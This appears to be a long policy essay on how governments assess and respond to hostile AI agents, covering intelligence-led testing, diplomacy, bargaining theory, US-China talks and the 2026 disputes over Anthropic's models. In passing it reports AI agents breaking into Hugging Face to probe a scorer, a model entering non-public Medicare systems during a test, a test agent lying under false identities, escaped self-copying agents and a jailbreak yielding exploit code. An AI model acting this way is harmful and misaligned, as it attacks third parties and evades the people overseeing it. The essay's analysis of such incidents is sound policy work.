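On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI and chose Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence since August 3, to lead it. Clayton is a lawyer who previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The Force's other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

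The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the government should play, so the report is due around February 1, 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the Force will review how the government learns about breaches and other AI incidents, and recommend ways to improve the response under existing law. That review could be valuable because, in July, the two companies themselves connected the break-in at Hugging Face with OpenAI's tests.

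The Force held its first meeting on October 15. The next day, Clayton told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical ability and that the United States had to stay ahead of them.

### The case for intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies can see evidence that nobody else can, such as intercepted messages and reports from a source in a foreign ministry. A civilian tester with access only to the model can measure its abilities but will usually learn nothing about the people behind it.

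The NSA also knows a great deal about breaking into computers, which matters when a test has to resemble a real attack. It now depends less on what developers choose to explain. A former federal official, quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, said that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, but that the government now felt ready to test a model itself.

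Secrecy also protects the tests, because developers who saw the questions could train their models to pass, deliberately or not. A detailed public account of how a model broke into a realistic network could help other attackers. IAPS welcomed the classified tests as part of a more systematic approach to security risks from advanced AI.

### The case against

The first drawback is that the NSA's evaluation data is not published. Because METR publishes its data, an outsider was able to check how accurate its time horizons are. Nobody outside the government can do the same for the NSA's benchmark. Developers see the NSA's assessments only "as appropriate", and the executive order does not require any report to Congress. In Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, critics also point out that the NSA director has the final say over which models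 cross a secret threshold.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A second worry is that political leaders will influence the findings. Critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or soften CAISSI's results to please the technology industry. Others thought those ties might bring the center more attention and money. There is no public evidence so far that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out because the results are not published.

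Clayton's two jobs could conflict, because he oversees the agencies that estimate how dangerous AI is and also coordinates the policy that those estimates might undermine. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that the new role covers domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton has already taken a public position on the main policy question, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". When an OpenAI engineer was arrested in October, accused of hiding a recording device in the company's office, Clayton said the case showed why winning the race was a national security matter. That is a policy conclusion, and others might have concluded from the same case that AI companies should slow down until they can protect their secrets.

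A report that a Chinese model is dangerous supports the policy of staying ahead, while a report that an American model is dangerous makes that policy harder to defend. Analysts can tell which report their director would prefer without being told, and this is likely to affect them in subtle ways.

William Casey, who ran the CIA for most of Reagan's presidency, sat in the cabinet and argued openly for particular policies. As a result, George Shultz, the secretary of state, came to distrust the agency's analysis. Some of Casey's estimates may have been right, but Shultz could no longer tell which ones to believe.

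Directive 203 offers some protection because it forbids analysts from shaping their judgments to suit a policy. Analysts who feel pressure can complain to an ombuds, an official who investigates bias and politicization. To keep the ombuds neutral, the directive bars the ombuds from holding any other position in the intelligence director's office, but it has no such rule for the director. The ombuds also reports to one of the director's deputies, which is awkward if the complaint concerns the director's own policy.

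Combining the jobs of intelligence director and policy coordinator makes every later estimate easier to doubt. In Clayton's defense, directors of national intelligence don't normally write estimates themselves, and someone who knows the secret evidence may coordinate policy better than someone who doesn't. But a president can get that benefit by having the intelligence director brief the person in charge of policy.

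US law also restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans. Many of the most capable AI companies are American, and their agents are as likely as any others to cause the next incident. A civilian center can ask these companies for logs without raising the same fears of surveillance as a request from an intelligence agency.

There are strong arguments for keeping intercepted messages and test questions secret, but much weaker ones for keeping the results secret. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek showed that a government can publish its conclusions about a model without giving attackers instructions. It would make sense to leave attribution to the intelligence agencies and have a civilian center measure models and publish what it safely can, with access to classified evidence when it needs it.

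### The British arrangement

Britain comes closer to that division. AISI, which tests models, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the Joint Intelligence Committee, a separate body in the Cabinet Office, is responsible for intelligence assessments. The separation is incomplete because AISI also works with defense and security agencies. But AISI still publishes its work, and when its own tests went wrong in July 2026, it released a detailed report on its mistakes. Its annual budget is about eight times that of CAISI.

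After the failures over Iraq, Britain's Butler review recommended in 2004 that the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which oversees intelligence assessments, should be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", and therefore probably in their last job. Someone who also ran the government's policy on the subject being assessed would find it hard to meet that standard.

British and American analysts use similar scales of likelihood, but the ranges differ. If an analyst in each country estimates a 42 percent chance that a group of agents is hostile, the American has to call it "unlikely", while the British analyst would call it "a realistic possibility", which sounds much more alarming. Governments that share assessments of AI-operated actors should include the number along with the words.

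## What diplomats contribute to the judgment

Analysts can estimate whether a foreign government is directing a group of AI agents, but they can't tell how that government will react if asked to stop them. Diplomats can find out by asking it. The host state, the country the agents operate from, can say whether it accepts responsibility. It can also hand over records that no foreign agency could lawfully seize, and order a data center to switch the agents off. Diplomats can also ask other governments whether they have seen the same agents at work.

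In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia could question OpenAI and raise the matter with the United States, an ally, but other victims may have no company to question or friendly government to approach.

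### From first inquiry to joint assessment

Suppose agents on rented servers in one country are breaking into the port computers of another. An exchange between the two governments might go like this:

1. The victim's diplomats privately send the host state the server addresses, the times of the intrusions and a sample of the commands. They ask it to preserve the logs and do not accuse it of anything.
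2. The host acknowledges the message and names an official with the authority to act on it.
3. The host asks the cloud company who rented the servers, and tells the victim what it has found.
4. The victim asks the host to pause the agents at an agreed minute. If the intrusions stop at that minute, somebody in the host country can control the agents. If some continue, there are probably copies elsewhere.
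5. Investigators from both countries compare records and write a joint assessment, or separate ones that list their disagreements.

The pause is the most informative step because the victim can observe the result on its own networks. It shows that the government can stop the attack, but not that the government is innocent, since one that had ordered the attack could stop it just as easily.

The exchange can also end at the third step. What the victim learns then depends on the host's reply:

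| Host state's reply | How much it tells the victim | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|
| The agents are ours | A great deal, since few states would falsely admit this | The agents' instructions and an immediate stop |
| They belong to a company here | Something, because the victim can check it | The company's logs and direct contact with its engineers |
| We found nothing | Little, unless the host explains where it looked | The cloud company's customer records |
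| No answer, or a refusal | That no help is coming. It is weak evidence of guilt | Help from countries where the agents' suppliers are based |

In 2007, weeks of cyberattacks on Estonia followed its decision to move a Soviet war memorial. Estonia asked Russia to help identify the attackers under a legal assistance treaty, and Russia replied that the treaty did not cover the request. Estonia then knew it had to plan its defenses without Russian help, although the refusal didn't prove that the Kremlin had directed the attacks.

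Formal requests for evidence are often slow, and an agent's operator could delete the logs in the meantime. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, can therefore ask one another to preserve data for at least 60 days while the formal request is processed. China and Russia have not joined the convention.

A host state can also be sincere but wrong, because its foreign ministry may not know what its intelligence service is doing, and the government may not know what a company's AI agents are doing. In the week of the Hugging Face attack, US diplomats could truthfully have told a foreign victim that they were unaware of any American involvement.

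Other governments can help fill such gaps. If the only victims are countries in a dispute with the host state, the pattern suggests that somebody chose them for political reasons. If the victims have nothing in common except one brand of software, that suggests the agent is attacking whatever it can get into. Diplomats need to ask where each government got its information, though, because two ministries that have read the same company's disclosure are not independent sources.

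### What the law requires of a host state

In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court ruled that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, but control over a territory does not by itself prove that a government knows what happens there.

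The victim's first message therefore matters legally as well as practically. Until it arrives, the host can plausibly say that it did not know about the agents, but that defense becomes much weaker once the host has the addresses and times.

UN expert groups with American, Chinese and Russian members applied the same principle to cyberspace in 2015 and 2021, as a voluntary norm. Under the 2021 report, a state doesn't have to monitor everything on its networks but should take reasonable steps once it learns of a problem, and notifying a state of a problem doesn't imply that the state is responsible for it. Governments disagree about whether the principle is also binding law. France and Germany consider it binding, while Britain and the United States said in 2021 that they had not seen enough state practice to establish such a rule.

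A separate set of rules, in articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, covers when a state is directly responsible for an act. A state answers for its own agencies, even when they exceed their orders, and for private groups that it instructs, directs or controls. The commission wrote these rules with people in mind. *When AI Agents Attack*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), says that states remain responsible for the cyber operations they deploy, but that responsibility becomes much harder to establish when an agent picks its own targets or escalates beyond its original limits. The sensible reading is that an agent is a tool of the ministry that deploys it, so the ministry can't excuse itself by saying that the agent acted on its own.

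Agents that escape from a private company are a harder case, because no official instructed them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the 2026 talks with China on AI, said in September that the Hugging Face breach "is the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. That is reasonable, but Washington would then find it awkward to reject the same answer from Beijing about a Chinese company. Either way, the host government would have to act once it knew about the escape.

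A state can also become responsible for an act afterward by adopting it as its own. The International Court of Justice found in 1980 that Iran had done this when its leaders endorsed the militants' seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. Diplomats should therefore make it easy for a host government to stop the agents without endorsing or apologizing for what they did. The government probably won't help if it thinks that helping will be treated as a confession.

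If the host does nothing, the victim's right to act alone is limited. It can take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, only against a state that has itself broken an obligation. If no state has, the victim can plead necessity. It must show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that it did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. No court has decided how either rule applies to an agent that nobody controls.

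### Europe's gaps

A host state can share records and shut agents down only if its own law and institutions allow it. Csernatoni and Pawlak studied the European Union's readiness for autonomous cyber operations and concluded that its rules suit human operators and predictable software. The EU's 2024 AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category. It also exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, where some of the most dangerous capabilities may emerge.

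Other European rules have a similar weakness. The Cybersecurity Package that the European Commission proposed in January 2026 concentrates on insecure components, foreign suppliers and attacks from outside. But an attacker can do harm without breaking in, by misdirecting an agent that already has permission to read a hospital's email. Certification before sale also helps less with agents than with ordinary software, because an agent may behave differently a month later, when it has new tools or has read a malicious document.

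The most important gap for diplomats is in reporting. Csernatoni and Pawlak call for shared channels for reporting unusual agent behavior and common standards for classifying failures. They argue that without these, the EU will struggle to tell isolated malfunctions from the start of a wider campaign. They also want clear rules on who can cut a hostile actor off from computing, hosting and payment services. A European government that received the victim's message in the example would need the authority to do this.

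Europe also depends on the United States for intelligence and for the most capable models. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and this in effect disabled them for all customers. Any European testers using either model to understand a suspected actor would have lost access without having a say.

The EU helped pay for the study, which recommends that the EU do more, but most of the study's criticisms are of the EU's own laws. The study is less persuasive on speed because it does not show how the proposed channels would produce a common position in time. The EU adopted its first sanctions for cyberattacks in July 2020, though some of the attacks dated from 2017. Member states still decide for themselves whom to blame, and all of them must normally agree to sanctions.

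### Why bargaining fails

When no host state or company can stop the agents, a government may wonder whether it could make a deal with the agents themselves. The political scientist James Fearon argued in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) that fighting destroys things both sides value, so there should nearly always be some agreement both would prefer. His paper set out the standard theory of why the two sides can still fail to reach one.

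Suppose agents have seized a block of computing power worth 1. The government has an 80 percent chance of taking it all back by force, and a fight would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. The government can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, and the agents can expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Any split that gives the government between 70 and 90 percent leaves both better off than a fight.

Private information is one of the two main reasons Fearon gave for why rational opponents may still fight. If the agents have hidden copies that reduce the government's real chance of winning to 50 percent, they can expect 0.4 from fighting and will refuse a share below 40 percent. The government doesn't know about the copies and still insists on 70 percent. The two demands add up to 110 percent, so no split satisfies both. The agents could reveal the copies, but that would help the government destroy them,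 and agents without copies would have every reason to claim to have them.

The other reason is that neither side may be able to bind itself to keep a promise. Suppose the computing power yields 1 in each of two six-month periods, and whoever wins a fight keeps it from then on. The agents are improving quickly, so the government's chance of winning will fall from 80 percent now to 30 percent in the second period. If it fights now, it can expect

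0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5

If it waits, the agents might let it have everything in the first period. In the second, they could offer it only what it would then get by fighting, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Its total would be

1 + 0.2 = 1.2

So the government attacks at once, although both sides would do better with a binding deal that gave the government 1.6 and the agents 0.4. The agents can expect only 0.3 from an immediate fight. They would like to promise to be generous later, but nobody could make them keep that promise.

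*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this model to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) and argues that both problems would be especially severe. People have trouble measuring what AI systems can do and understanding how they work, and humans and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same facts. Sudden jumps in AI capabilities could shift power faster than any agreement could allow for. The two sides might also lack focal points, which are obvious limits, such as a river or a ban on a certain weapon, that human enemies have kept to in war without a formal agreement.

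Goldstein proposes better measurement, which would reduce private information, and a cap on improvements in AI, which would slow the shift in power that makes the government attack in the example. He also suggests designing AI systems to resemble humans and letting them take part in democratic institutions. These last two proposals are harder to accept, because an AI that resembles people more closely might be easier to understand but also better at manipulating them, and a right to participate in politics would be difficult to take back from a system that turned out to be hostile.

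### Talking to the agents

Goldstein's paper concerns systems more capable and more unified than the agents governments have encountered so far. A government can bargain only with a counterpart that has reasonably stable aims and can deliver what it promises. An agent that speaks for itself may have no authority over its other copies, and an agent with a fixed task may want nothing from a government except to see that task completed.

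Communication can still be useful without the offer of a deal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were largely trying to find out about an automated scorer that OpenAI was not using. A message telling them so would have removed their main reason for the attack, if they had believed it. They might well not have, since any defender could have posted the same message to get rid of them, whether or not it was true. Even this simple case therefore runs into Fearon's problem of private information.

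Talking to the agents need not give them legal standing. Governments talk to hostage takers without recognizing them, and under the Geneva Conventions, applying basic humanitarian rules to a rebel group does not change its legal status. The political risk is greater, because public negotiations could lead people to treat the agents as a party with legitimate claims. Such negotiations would also suit a person or company that wanted to hide behind its software. If there is any chance that a person or company is responsible, a government should keep pressing them instead.

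A more serious danger is that a deceptive actor may use the talks to learn what defenders know or to manipulate the negotiators. Talks also give it time. If 100 copies grow in number by 10 percent a day and the government stops removing them during a week of talks, it will face about 195 copies at the end. The UK test agent that invented false identities kept deceiving people after somebody challenged it in public, so catching an agent in one lie may not end the deception.

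A government that decides to talk should therefore keep removing copies of the agents while it does so. Its negotiators should have no power to make concessions and should use equipment that isn't connected to its networks. They can ask the agents what they are trying to do, correct a false belief the agents hold, or order them to stop, then check what happens. None of this works if the agents don't answer, as happened in the RAND exercise.

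### The United States and China

Rival governments also struggle to agree about AI because they hold private information and cannot enforce each other's promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that unenforceable promises are the greater danger as one state approaches superintelligence, because its rival may prefer to strike before falling permanently behind. American and Chinese officials have so far aimed more modestly for a way to tell each other when an AI system has gone wrong.

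The first US-China talks on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024 after Xi Jinping and President Biden met in California in 2023, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to four people who were there, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

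The Trump administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Officials then quietly discussed reviving an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. At the summit the two leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed the following week, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The agreement left much unsettled. *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

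An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that trade negotiators took over much of the coordination. It helps that they meet often and know one another, but they are also likely to steer the talks toward export controls, the issue on which the Swiss meeting had stalled. Former US officials still saw a security benefit, because talks would give Washington some insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials would presumably gain similar insight into the United States.

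The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026) reported that there was little progress by mid-September and that senior US officials doubted anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. On September 25, at the end of Xi's visit, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "SI", for super intelligence.

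Four days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for US companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The two positions are partly compatible, since governments can warn each other about accidents without adopting common rules. But agreeing on what counts as an accident worth reporting, which such warnings require, is a small piece of joint governance.

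Bessent continued to develop the channel. In early October, he told Axios that Chinese officials had not realized how powerful their own open-source models were, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

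Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, days after Washington had tightened its chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement mentions that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so neither government could easily hold the other to it. At the Asia-Pacific summit the same week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

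The clearest public sign of a change in Chinese thinking came in September, when China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that the article reflected private thinking inside Xi's government about the growing risks.

That is very different from the dismissive attitude in Switzerland, although the spy chief also worried that people could use AI to threaten political and ideological stability, according to The News International. A government that fears loss of control may still hide its own accident, especially if reporting it would reveal what its models can do.

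The channel was still mostly a plan in mid-November. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Similar gaps have caused trouble before. In January 1995, Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

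Even a well-run channel would have carried no warning during the attack on Hugging Face, because the US government did not know that an American company's agents were responsible. The government can only pass on what companies report, so the channel depends on domestic rules that require companies to report quickly. Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could choose duty officers and a reporting threshold without agreeing on anything else about AI.

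## How executives turn an assessment into a decision

A president, minister or agency head has to decide whether to act against the suspected actor even if a foreign ministry takes days to answer diplomats' questions or never does. Analysts often still disagree about what the actor is. The decision depends on how likely the actor is to be hostile, and on how much harm would come from acting against a harmless actor or failing to act against a hostile one.

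### A threshold for action

Let *p* be the probability that the actor is hostile. If the government acts against a harmless actor, the false alarm costs F. If it leaves a hostile actor alone, the missed threat costs M, the harm that acting would have prevented. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

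which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose officials think a missed threat would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for acting is then 1/20, or 5 percent. In the earlier example of testing a claim of harmlessness, an actor that passed an ordinary test still had a 6.6 percent chance of being hostile, and one that passed an intrusive inspection had a 0.6 percent chance. Under the rule, officials would act against the first actor but not the second.

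This can be hard to accept, because about 14 out of 15 actors with a 6.6 percent chance of being hostile are harmless. A government that shut them all down would mostly be punishing innocent actors, so it has good reason to look for measures that do less damage when it is wrong.

### Why reversible measures need less evidence

A measure that the government can undo does less damage if the actor turns out to be harmless, but it may also prevent less harm. If it prevents only a share *s* of the harm, the threshold becomes F / (F + s × M). The table below compares three measures using invented figures, in which permanently shutting down a harmless actor does 1 unit of damage and missing a threat does 19. The last three columns show each measure's expected benefit compared with doing nothing.

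| Measure | Cost if the actor is harmless | Harm prevented if it is hostile | Threshold | Benefit at 0.6% | Benefit at 6.6% | Benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 0.005 | 20% | 0.13% | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Two-day pause | 0.05 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Permanent shutdown | 1 | 100% | 5% | −0.88 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

At 0.6 percent, closer monitoring is enough. At 6.6 percent, a shutdown is better than doing nothing, but a pause is better than either. Shutdown becomes the best choice only above about 9 percent. A leader who considers only whether to shut the actor down could therefore choose shutdown at 6.6 percent and miss the better option of a pause.

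A pause also gives investigators time to gather evidence, a benefit the table leaves out, but it reveals to a hostile actor that it is under suspicion. A measure the government can reverse may still have permanent effects on other people. If the agents schedule operations at a hospital, a two-day pause could permanently harm some patients.

### Agreeing on the evidence and disagreeing about the costs

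Two advisers can accept the same 6.6 percent estimate that an actor is a threat and still give opposite advice. If one thinks a missed threat is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 5 percent and the government should act. If the other thinks it is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent and the government should not act. More intelligence about the actor might not settle their disagreement, which is about how bad each error would be.

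Analysts who disagree about the evidence sometimes still support the same decision. If the threshold for acting is a 5 percent chance of hostility, an analyst who estimates 7 percent and one who estimates 40 percent both support acting. Estimates of the harm from acting or not acting can differ far more widely than these probabilities. One official may be thinking of a stolen database and another of a national blackout. One may count only the losses of the company that the government shuts down, while another includes the losses of its customers and of every company that becomes afraid to report an accident.

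Some of these differences are factual, and economists or engineers can help narrow them. Others concern values, such as how many lost jobs a small reduction in the chance of a disaster would justify. Leaders who settle these questions of value should have to state the figures they use. Directive 203, which sets American standards for intelligence analysis, protects estimates of probability from political pressure, but it doesn't cover a leader's estimates of harm. An official who wants to act can therefore describe a worse disaster without changing the intelligence.

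### Hostile intent and other legal tests

An executive also needs legal authority to act. For the US military, the main rules on self-defense are the standing rules of engagement that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005. The rules allow forces to respond to a hostile act or to hostile intent, defined as "the threat of imminent use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property they have been told to protect. Commanders judge whether a use of force is imminent from everything they know at the time, and "imminent" does not have to mean immediate.

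This definition suits AI-operated actors in that it concerns a threat of force rather than malice, so a commander doesn't have to decide whether an agent hates anyone or wants anything. The force requirement fits them less well, because agents so far have mostly stolen credentials and copied files. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives examples of cyber operations that would probably count as force, such as causing a meltdown at a nuclear plant or opening a dam above a populated area. The Hugging Face breach fell far short of that level, but the deadly attack in the RAND exercise might well have qualified.

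Imminence is also hard to judge. A ship's crew can watch an aircraft approach, but an agent inside a power company's network may look the same whether it is spying, completing an exercise or about to cut off the electricity. The rules call for a warning when time and circumstances permit, but an agent may never read the warning or see any connection to its task. Silence can mislead even when the other side is human. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that had not answered its radio warnings, killing all 290 people on board.

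The rules on self-defense mostly govern operations outside the United States. If the agents run on a server in Virginia, the FBI and the courts would normally act first. Sanctions apply to people and organizations. An agent with no principal is neither, so the Treasury would probably have to sanction whoever hosts it or handles its money.

No government is publicly known to have used these powers against an independent AI-operated actor. The nearest precedents are two US decisions in 2026 about the company Anthropic and its models, made under laws on exports and government purchasing. Anthropic had an address, lawyers and strong reasons to comply, but officials could not count on any of these when dealing with an agent that nobody controls.

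### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for cyberdefense. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

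Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, issued the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Freifeld of Reuters, which saw a copy, reports that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

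The evidence turned out to include a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic then tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

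The government justified its decision mostly after making it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were CAISI's job. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original safeguards and the later ones were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since even very strong safeguards might be inadequate for a sufficiently dangerous model, but the public has no evaluation to check them against.

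The two sides were partly arguing about different harms. If the harm at issue is what the Amazon researchers obtained, the order prevented very little, because an attacker could have used another model. In the earlier example, a missed threat does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the order prevented only 5 percent of the harm from a threat, the threshold for acting would rise from a 5 percent probability of a threat to 51 percent. The government could reply that a gap in the safeguards might lead to a larger one, and that Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself called better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. That is a serious argument for investigating and fixing the gap quickly, but a weaker one for withdrawing both versions worldwide before anyone had established that a larger gap existed.

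Lutnick could issue the order without approval from outside the Commerce Department because he used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Kessler said such letters do not require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a license application does. Just Security called the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented. At the hearing, Democrats objected to making policy through private letters, and Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than fund more enforcement.

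The legal basis was uncertain too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the main regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, whereas the order covered nearly all foreigners. The law also treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Fable 5's users receive answers, not the model's weights or code. The department could argue that foreign developers can use many answers to train a rival model. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

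It did so in stages. On June 26 it allowed approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both versions. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and faster warnings about misuse.

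The order was easy to reverse and produced a better safeguard, but the government began with the broadest measure and only later found a narrower one. It could have asked for the new filter with a short deadline and kept the worldwide suspension in reserve. Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. That may encourage developers to cooperate, but it also gives them a reason to withhold worrying test results.

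### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The public record of the Pentagon's decision is much fuller, because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its reasons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

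On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel its help as a company essential to national security. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

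Both announcements of the decision came before the government's only written analysis of the risk, a four-page memo dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memo. He had a stake in the dispute because he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

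Michael mainly claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested every new version first. The government didn't dispute this but argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Judge Rita Lin observed that many suppliers could do the same, and that the only difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic, which officials had linked to the company's public criticism. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

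Hegseth had relied on two laws, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how differently they define a supply-chain risk:

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
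| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, so it doesn't apply to a company that openly insists on contract terms. She found no sign that the Pentagon had considered less intrusive measures, as the law requires. She also found that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for protected speech and by denying it a chance to respond before the penalties took effect.

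In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao ruled that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, as the other law defines the term, by training it to refuse certain tasks. They accepted that the company might have noble intentions but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). They also rejected the constitutional claims, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions, and had given it prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision. Katsas worried that a critical defense system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage,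 not to penalize an American company that openly builds limits into its products.

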